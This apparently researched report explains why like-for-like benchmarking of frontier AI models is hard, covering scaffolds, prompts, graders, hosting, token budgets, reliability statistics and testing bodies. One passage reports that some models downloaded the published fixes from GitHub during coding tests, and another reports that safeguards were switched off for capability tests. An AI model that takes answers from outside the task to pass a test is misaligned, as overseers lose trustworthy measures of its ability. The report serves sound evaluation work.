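# Standardised testing of frontier AI models: why like-for-like benchmarks are hard to run and what a shared testing body would require

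## What a like-for-like test of an AI model is, and who tests models today

Standardised testing of AI models means giving competing models the same tasks under known conditions, so that people can compare the results. This report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm Z.ai. Businesses use test results to choose a model, and governments use them to judge how far a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Many organisations run such tests, but as of December 2026 no authoritative body runs the same tests under the same conditions on every leading model and publishes the results.

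AI models are usually tested with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition in which researchers choose a benchmark as "a shared framework for comparing AI models". In practice, testers who use the same benchmark often have little else in common in their methods. Two testers can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores, because a score depends on much besides the model.

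### One coding task, from instruction to score

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of real faults in open-source software. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, describes the benchmark in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For each task, the tester gives the model a software project, such as the web framework Django, and a written description of a fault. The description might be a user's complaint that a web form rejects a valid date. The model has to find the cause in the code and repair it.

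A language model on its own only reads and writes text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and retries. In a software repair task, for example, the scaffold sends the model a complaint about a fault and an instruction to fix it. The model might then output a request to search the project for the code that handles dates. The scaffold runs the search on an isolated computer and returns the result as text. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit, usually a set number of tokens, the small units of text a model processes. Tokens are also the usual measure of inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a repair can fail the task even if it had found the fault.

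To score the model, the tester runs small programs that check whether the form now accepts the date and whether the rest of the software still works. CAISI reports the percentage of these checks that the changed code passes. In July 2026 it measured 87.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 81.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 75.3% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It noted that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because the model's standing instructions, the scaffold and the token budget differ.

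Even the list of tasks varies. The full set has 500 problems, but CAISI describes a set of 489. OpenAI ran only 477 on its models o3 and o4-mini because of trouble with the computing environments, according to *Why benchmarking is hard*, an essay by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that runs benchmarks itself.

Testers also differ in elicitation, which is how hard they try to get a model's best performance. They may try different instructions, repair a tool that the model keeps misusing, or allow it more tokens. CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it, although the prompt only tells the model to set out an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence.

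### Two meanings of "like-for-like"

A like-for-like test is one in which differences in score can be credited to the models and not to how the tester handled each of them. Testers pursue this in two ways. One is to give every model identical conditions, with the same instructions, scaffold and token limit. The other is to give each model the setup in which it does best, which is often the developer's own product, such as Anthropic's coding program Claude Code. The choice can change the winner, as in this invented example of two models on a coding benchmark:

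| Setup | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same plain scaffold for both | 70% | 65% |
| Best available scaffold for each | 74% | 80% |

Suppose B's developer trained it to edit files with a special tool that the plain scaffold lacks. A then wins under identical conditions, B wins when each model has its best setup, and both results are correct. Identical conditions suit a researcher who wants to know which model does more with the same equipment. Testing each model with its best setup suits a buyer who will use the developer's product anyway. It also suits a government that wants to know the most harm someone could do with a model today, since an attacker has no reason to use a plain scaffold.

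Neither method is fully neutral. A common scaffold favours whichever model learned to work with similar tools. Tuning the setup for each model makes the scores depend partly on the tester's effort, so if a tester spends three weeks on B and an afternoon on A, B may score higher because of the extra work. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold also tempts testers to keep adjusting it until the score on that one benchmark rises. It recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products to assess the limits of what models can do. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an online proposal for outside auditing, suggests that when a company wants to use its own tools, the auditor should run both setups and report both scores. This costs more but seems sounder, because readers can see how much a model's score depends on the software around it.

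In practice, testers mix the two approaches. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI leaves each model at its developer's default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, so the temperature can differ between models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends, including maximum thinking, but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. To check that it had not handicapped GLM-5.2, it first reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two public benchmarks. A test under "identical conditions" therefore needs a written list of what the tester holds constant and what it leaves to the developer.

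### Capability, safety and company practice

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a safety test measures what it will do, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or resists an attacker who hides instructions in an email. An audit of a company's practices examines people and procedures, for example whether the developer followed its own safety policy before a release. An auditor needs documents and interviews, which a benchmark cannot supply.

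CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows how far capability and safety can diverge on the same tasks. In ExploitBench, a model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 recent security flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. To measure capability, CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the possible steps, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. To measure safety, CAISI turned the safeguards on, ran ten of the tasks and counted the messages before a model refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused these tasks, but it did refuse most of a separate set of plainly malicious requests.

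A single overall score would hide all of this. Safety scores are also harder to compare across developers because part of the protection comes from filters outside the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, run the model without such filters, and remove its trained refusals.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers can test their models more thoroughly than anyone else because they have full access, can start long before release, and know which settings suit the model. They also decide which results the public sees. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers named in the announcements of 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. The most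 popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the tenth most popular appeared in 24.5%.

Some of this scatter is reasonable, because the sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, which wouldn't be expected to share a benchmark with a coding model. Developers also drop old tests when the best models have nearly solved them. Other findings are harder to justify. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models. They also described the same test in different ways. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, presented it as a test of coding, and xAI at one point filed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". None of the 231 benchmarks addressed safety, but Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers usually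 put safety results. Their figures therefore describe what companies advertise and not everything they disclose.

When developers do report on the same benchmark, their scores on simple tests mostly seem accurate. Epoch AI compared leading models' self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with its own measurements and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. This check is fairly loose, because CAISI's margin of error on the same benchmark was about two percentage points, and with a margin that size a score inflated by three points would pass. In at least one case the gap was larger. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings, which testers often do not publish.

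Broader claims hold up less well. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The two parties used different tasks, so this does not prove that Z.ai misreported anything, but a buyer who relied on the announcement alone would have overestimated the model.

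### Who tests from outside

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, in some cases before release, and depends on their cooperation. Since November 2023, it has built one of the largest teams in the world for evaluating capabilities that may pose risks. It chooses its tasks for that purpose, so its results are of limited use to someone who wants to know which model is best at accounting.

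The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) holds a similar position in the United States. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work uses the abbreviation CAISI. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and has since renegotiated them. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often give CAISI versions of their models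 with reduced safeguards or none.

This is better access than almost any other outsider has, but the public sees little of the results. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). NIST (2026) still released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, which included scores for three American models. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

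NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a separate programme launched in July, comes closer in design to a shared test (NIST, 2026). Anyone may submit a model, and NIST runs every model on the same data, which developers have never seen, and scores them all the same way. NIST plans a public leaderboard and eventually hundreds of tasks, but at launch the programme had three tasks and results for a single model. All three tasks involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which is very different from the abilities that worry governments.

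UK AISI and CAISI both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network has run some joint tests, but it mainly produces guidance, which evaluators are free to ignore. Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), includes advice on elicitation and on keeping evaluations comparable, from the settings under which a model answers to the scoring criteria, as UK AISI explains in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has legal powers to evaluate models, which it uses to check whether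 developers comply with the law rather than to rank models.

The non-profit METR is best known for estimating how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR and Apollo Research, a similar organisation, carry out some safety evaluations in partnership with developers. Epoch AI, another non-profit, works mostly independently of developers. It runs several benchmarks with consistent, documented settings, repeats most of them many times, and publishes the models' answers for most of them. It cannot report on models that companies keep for internal use, and it relies on other people's results for benchmarks that would cost too much to run. Its funding comes mostly from philanthropic grants and donations, with some from commissioned projects.

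Commercial firms fill part of the gap. Artificial Analysis combines results from several benchmarks into an index that ranks models soon after release. Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models and withheld the questions from developers. The best models got about 67% right, and they answered most of the questions they had themselves marked as potentially dangerous.

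### What an authoritative body would add

DualChem shows that one organisation can run one test on nearly the whole field. An authoritative body would have to do the same across many subjects, under a single published protocol. That protocol would have to fix the tasks as well as the conditions, because tests of the same subject can rank models differently. On two software engineering tests run by CAISI, Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench.

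The body would also need assured access to every frontier developer's models, including unreleased ones. UK AISI and CAISI have such access only while the companies agree to it, and Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis generally have to wait for release. If one leading company can stay out, or take part only in the tests it expects to win, the table of results will have the same defect as the announcements that Baack and colleagues studied.

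A shared testing body would publish the results in comparable form, including those that embarrass a developer or a government. The results would also have consequences. The EU AI Office can act against a company that breaks the AI Act, but a poor score on a common test does not by itself oblige a developer anywhere to delay or change a model.

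## How prompts, tools and software around the model change the score

Besides the scaffold, a tester has to choose the prompt, the sampling settings such as temperature, the computer on which programs run, the grader that marks the output, and the company that hosts the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that the prompt now matters little on simple tests, while the scaffold and the hosting company can matter a lot.

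### Prompts, sampling settings and chance

GPQA Diamond is about as simple as a benchmark gets, with 198 science questions and four possible answers to each, but Epoch AI found that four popular code libraries each use a different prompt for it. Two of the prompts tell the model to think step by step and two don't. Two ask for a last line in a fixed format, such as "Answer: B". The default temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth.

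Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Six points would look like a clear lead on a leaderboard, but chance could account for all of it. Suppose the 198 questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. If a model would answer a share p of the whole pool correctly, its score on n questions has a standard error of

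√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.77 and n = 198, the standard error is 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 6 points either way, so a score of 77% is compatible with a range of 71% to 83%. The full range of scores that Epoch AI observed fits inside that interval. The formula somewhat overstates the uncertainty in comparing prompts, because every prompt was tested on the same questions. But Epoch AI also saw swings of this size when it repeated a single setup unchanged, so the experiment gives little reason to think that any prompt is better than another.

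Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Testers often run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. This evens out random variation in the model's answers, but it can't remove the effect of chance in which 198 questions the benchmark contains.

Prompts and settings can still lower a score substantially when they don't suit the way a model tends to respond. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The prompt for one benchmark, CyberMetric, showed the answer format with a placeholder where the letter should go, and four models mishandled it. Google's Gemma-4 copied the placeholder instead of answering, and two others mostly returned nothing. All four gave valid answers once the placeholder was removed.

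Test settings can change a model's score by tens of points without changing its ability in cybersecurity. The CyberMetric paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the code released with it in effect always picks the most likely next word. This discrepancy changed the score of Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in security, by 40 points. Another benchmark stops the model's output at the first line break. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 starts a new line while it is still reasoning, so it never reached an answer, and fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points. Larger models are affected too. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a benchmark whose output limit was too low for OpenAI's service to accept, and 81.4% with a higher limit.

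### The scaffold

In Epoch AI's analysis, the choice of scaffold affected scores more than any other choice in setting up a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15 points.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. In one of their examples, from a set of difficult code-repair tasks called SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models tested in the standard scaffold spanned only 4.9 points, from 41.0% to 45.9%. If the weakest of the six gained the same 9.5 points from a better scaffold while the others kept the standard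 one, it would move from last place to first. These figures come from a leaderboard kept by Morph, a vendor of coding tools, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models (GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) in each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Switching scaffolds changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5. GLM-5.1 came second in the simplest scaffold, last in the middle one and first in the most elaborate.

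The study's design made this result more likely, however. The simplest scaffold could not retry a failed command or shorten an overlong history, and Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because their coding scores were already close. Three of the six ranking reversals they count also depend on a gap of half a point, or one attempt out of 200.

The largest comparison with current models comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. One was a set of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, on which Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored as follows:

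| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Claude led by 7.9 points in OpenHands but trailed by 30 points in PI, so a tester who used only one of the two would have ranked the models differently depending on which one it was. The OpenHands lead could easily be due to chance, because it amounts to five tasks out of 63 and the standard error of such a difference is about nine points. The PI gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

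Li and colleagues read the logs to find out why a scaffold suits one model and not another. PI sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most of its commands in PI, which protects it from such hangs. OpenHands ends a run after the model repeats the same failing action several times. This rule stopped 55 runs, 48 of them with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Models could usually fix their mistakes if the scaffold reported the error in a form they could use.

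Models did not always get their best scores with their developer's own scaffold. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, but OpenAI's Codex did not give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of them. A tester who wants each model's best score therefore has to try other scaffolds too.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) questions whether published scaffold effects are as large as they look, because almost nobody had checked how much scores change when the same test is rerun. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the test unchanged. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences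 between scaffolds were within five points.

The results also show that random variation between runs can look like a real difference between scaffolds. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference when that run was analysed alone. Across both runs, no difference between scaffolds was significant.

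Liu and Han did find real effects in certain pairings of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. On the hardest tasks, however, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

Other studies disagree on how much scaffolds change scores. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found neither product significantly better than METR's default scaffolds. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, measured differences of 0 to 8 points, mostly not significant, although the tokens used per solved task differed up to 40-fold. Jason Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and found that scores for the same model differed by up to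 28 points, according to a summary in *Mingbird* (2026). *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports how often four models followed banking conduct rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when the scaffold included a reviewing step and last when the model had to search for the bank's policy, although the error margins of models ranked next to each other overlapped.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each group compared. Liu and Han used three polished products on well-known tasks, Zhang and colleagues included a deliberately bare scaffold, and Li and colleagues used harder tasks with time limits of up to eight hours, which leave more room for a run to go wrong. Scores also depend on how well the tester connects the scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A scaffold that adds five points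 to every model doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking changes when a scaffold helps some models more than others, and even Liu and Han, the most sceptical of these researchers, found cases of that.

### The computer on which the model works

Two testers can use the same scaffold and still give the model different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that varied only the memory and processor limits. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

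Strict resource limits crash programs, which explains part of the difference. The share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% as the limits loosened. But the score hardly changed up to about three times the recommended resources, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra memory let the model use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software, which uses up a small machine's memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. Loosening the limit therefore shifts the advantage from models that use little memory to models that use heavy tools.

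The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service slows down when it is busy, though they haven't measured this formally. They recommend being sceptical of leads below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted Anthropic's method and, for version 4.0, set time, processor and memory limits for each task.

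Internet access is another setting that testers have to match. Liu and Han allowed it in early runs but discarded those runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. In its runs of *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution.

### The grader

To mark a multiple-choice answer, the grader first has to find it in the model's response. Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark that calculated scores using only the answers its grader could read. The grader could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so the model scored 100%. With all 1,000 answers counted it scored 0.2%, and with a common set of rules for prompts and grading it scored 70.9%.

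The scoring method can also decide which model wins. On RedSage-Bench, a tester can let the model write an answer and extract the letter of the option it chose, or skip the written answer and take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Qwen3.6 beat Gemma-4 by 85.9% to 45.7% with written answers but lost by 59.2% to 86.6% with probabilities. Berriche and colleagues regard neither method as better in general.

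When all eight benchmarks were put through one standard procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. GPT-5.4 was the exception. The new rankings aren't necessarily the right ones, because the standard procedure relies on another AI model to judge the answers, and other choices would be defensible. The largest changes are also untypical. Different ways of extracting an answer moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points. A grading rule can therefore make little difference to most models but badly distort the scores of a few, and the small average error can hide this when models are compared.

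In the worst case, the scaffold and the grader together produce a score that doesn't reflect the model's ability at all. In ComtradeBench, a model collects trade records from an unreliable data service. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that two leading models averaged 97.5 on this test, while a simple script with no AI scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, so the model had little left to do. The grader checked the format of the records but not their content, so invented records scored as high as correct ones. When the researchers gave the scaffold's jobs to the models and compared the records with the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1.

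Some benchmarks require a second AI model. In tau-bench, which simulates customer service, another model plays the customer. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this second model can change the score considerably, so testers also have to use the same version of it in every run.

### The route to the model

Developers and hosting companies offer access to models through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for sending requests. Many testers prefer a widely supported format that OpenAI introduced, because the same code then works for almost every model. Using this format can lower the score, however. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench between its own interface and the common one. Both companies have an interest in getting testers to use their preferred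 interface.

For open-weight models, the tester also has to choose a host, since many companies run the same downloadable files. Epoch AI tested several of them through different hosts on GPQA Diamond, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts rejected requests because of traffic limits, and others returned empty answers or cut answers off before the advertised limit. In one case, the host did not receive the setting for how hard the model should reason, so low, medium and high effort gave the same result. Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the errors persisted after three retries, which is stricter than its usual practice and makes the differences look larger. But a tester who doesn't check for such errors will record them as the model's mistakes.

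Hosts ran newer models worst, with the recently released GLM-4.6 running noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This is a problem for independent testers, who want to publish soon after a release. The developer's own service is a useful reference, but testers may not want to send it secret questions. Testers can avoid the problem by running the model on their own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but for a closed model they need the developer to provide the files.

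### Why developers' own scores often hold up

Developers' published scores can be close to independent ones, despite the many ways a score can go wrong. When Epoch AI checked eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores, the largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by an average of 1.4 points, and two were lower.

The check was loose, since only a gap of about four to six points would have counted as significant, and it covered only models from 2023 to 2025. It also used a benchmark on which the model needs no tools and runs no programs, which removes two of the main sources of variation in longer tasks, the scaffold and the computer.

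Published scores on long coding tasks vary much more. In November 2026, Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* listed a top score of 61.5% in the scaffold that Scale AI applies to every model, and 89.9% among developer-reported results. The two top scores belong to different models, so the scaffold can't explain the whole gap. Still, a reader who saw only the two numbers could easily mistake the gap for a difference in ability. Both kinds of score may well be reported honestly, but they can come from very different tests.

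### How reliably a benchmark ranks models

A larger benchmark shrinks the error from the choice of questions, but it does nothing about a scaffold that happens to suit one model. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how much each source of error contributes. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores into parts. Four parts matter for ranking models:

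- **Model:** lasting differences between models, which are what the ranking should capture.
- **Model-scaffold:** the extent to which particular scaffolds favour particular models.
- **Model-task:** the extent to which particular tasks favour particular models.
- **Residual:** everything else, including luck in a single attempt.

If every model attempts the same t tasks in each of s scaffolds, and V stands for the variance of each part, then

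reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model-scaffold)/s + V(model-task)/t + V(residual)/(s × t)]

A reliability of 1 means the test ranks models exactly as their average performance over all similar tasks and scaffolds would, and 0 means the ranking is pure noise. The general difficulty of a task or quality of a scaffold doesn't appear in the formula because it raises or lowers all models' scores together.

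Take an invented benchmark with variances of 1 for model, 0.5 for model-scaffold and 1 for model-task. Hardy and colleagues measure variance on a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, on which the residual is fixed at about 3.29. With one scaffold and 100 tasks, reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.01 + 0.033), or about 0.65. The tester can also spend the same 100 attempts per model in other ways:

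| Design | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 scaffold, 100 tasks | 100 | 0.65 |
| 2 scaffolds, 50 tasks in each | 100 | 0.77 |
| 4 scaffolds, 25 tasks in each | 100 | 0.83 |
| 10 scaffolds, 10 tasks in each | 100 | 0.85 |
| 1 scaffold, endless tasks | unlimited | 0.67 |

With one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, because adding tasks does not reduce the 0.5. Spreading the same number of attempts across four scaffolds makes reliability much higher. Going from four scaffolds to ten adds almost nothing, because each scaffold then gets so few tasks.

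These gains depend on the model-scaffold variance. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.5, as it might be with polished scaffolds that suit all the models about equally, one scaffold with 100 tasks would reach 0.915 and four scaffolds with 25 tasks would reach 0.921, so the extra scaffolds would hardly be worth the effort. How a testing body should spend its money therefore depends on the size of scaffold effects, which is disputed.

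Hardy and colleagues estimated the real variances from 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 when they ranked complete pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 when they ranked the models alone. An advantage that a model gets from a particular scaffold is a real property of the pair, but it is a source of error when ranking the model alone. A leaderboard can therefore be an excellent guide for choosing a product, even if it is a poor guide to which model is better.

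More tasks would have helped little. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, the estimate would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153 with unlimited tasks, and it would not rise by more than 0.10 on any benchmark. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how well the rankings from two scaffolds agree. The figure for Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, but the 95% interval was wide, from 0.004 to 0.577.

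Spreading the same total number of tasks over several benchmarks helped more. For a ranking across many kinds of task, reliability rose from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. Adding benchmarks doesn't remove the need for more scaffolds, however, because a scaffold that favours one model on every benchmark still distorts the average.

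### Choosing between one scaffold, several scaffolds and disclosure

The simplest remedy is to test every model in the same scaffold. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, does this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, using Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. The rules are easy to explain, and the tester spends no more effort on one model than on another. But the ranking holds only for that scaffold, as the results of Li and colleagues show. A permanent public scaffold would also give developers a reason to train their models for it. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower in another.

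The second remedy is to run every model in each of several scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues regard two models in two scaffolds as the minimum for separating the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. This need not take more attempts, as the invented example shows, but engineers must connect each scaffold to the benchmark and keep it working. A badly connected scaffold would add error of its own. The tester also has to decide which scaffolds to include, which is a smaller version of the problem of choosing a single scaffold.

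An easier option is to disclose the settings behind each score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a standard card that lists them, including tools, time limits and retry rules. Current practice falls well short of that. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of 72 settings from the documentation alone. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page usefully attributes each score to a combination of model and scaffold instead of to the model alone. But disclosure doesn't make two scores comparable, because readers can learn that one model had more memory or a better scaffold without knowing how many points that added.

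A shared testing body should combine the three. It could keep the prompt, computer, grader and interface the same wherever possible, because differences there mostly add noise. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests publishing two scores for each model, one from a common scaffold and one from the developer's own. The body could do this and publish the full settings too. A pilot with more scaffolds would show whether two are enough. The body should also keep the models' raw answers so it can correct a grading mistake without paying to run the whole test again.

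Finally, a testing body should repeat some runs unchanged and call a result a tie when the gap between models is no larger than the variation between identical runs. On many leaderboards, that would leave the top places undecided. Liu and Han calculated that even with 445 tasks, one run of each setup would reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. The six leading models on SWE-bench Pro were separated by 4.9 points.

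## How computing budget and number of attempts change the score

Testers who use the same scaffold, computer and grader still have to decide when to stop a run. Most set a cap on tokens, time, money or steps. For years the exact cap hardly mattered, because models usually got stuck long before they reached it. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that this had changed around November 2025, with newer models able to make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as cybersecurity tests usually allowed.

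### A score as one point on a curve

Suppose a model makes five runs at a task. Four of them succeed, after 0.5, 2, 6 and 30 million tokens, and the fifth never does. With a cap of 1 million tokens the model scores 20%, with 10 million it scores 60%, and with 50 million it scores 80%. In general, if run i first reaches a correct answer after κᵢ tokens, the score at budget t is

S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / (total number of runs)

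A published score shows how the model performed at the budget the tester chose. If a larger budget would still raise the score, the published score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

On UK AISI's private cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the score, so each equal gain takes about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

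A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens that any AI agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. One of UK AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Token use also rises with difficulty on *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning questions, and the growth is roughly exponential.

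A fixed budget can understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. An older model would fail the longest tasks at any budget, so the cap barely lowers its score, while a newer model fails tasks it could have solved with more tokens. UK AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Over the past year, the trend in this task length was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

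The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, however, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. UK AISI also found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens. Testers need harder tasks as well as a bigger budget for models that strong.

### How UK AISI measured the effect

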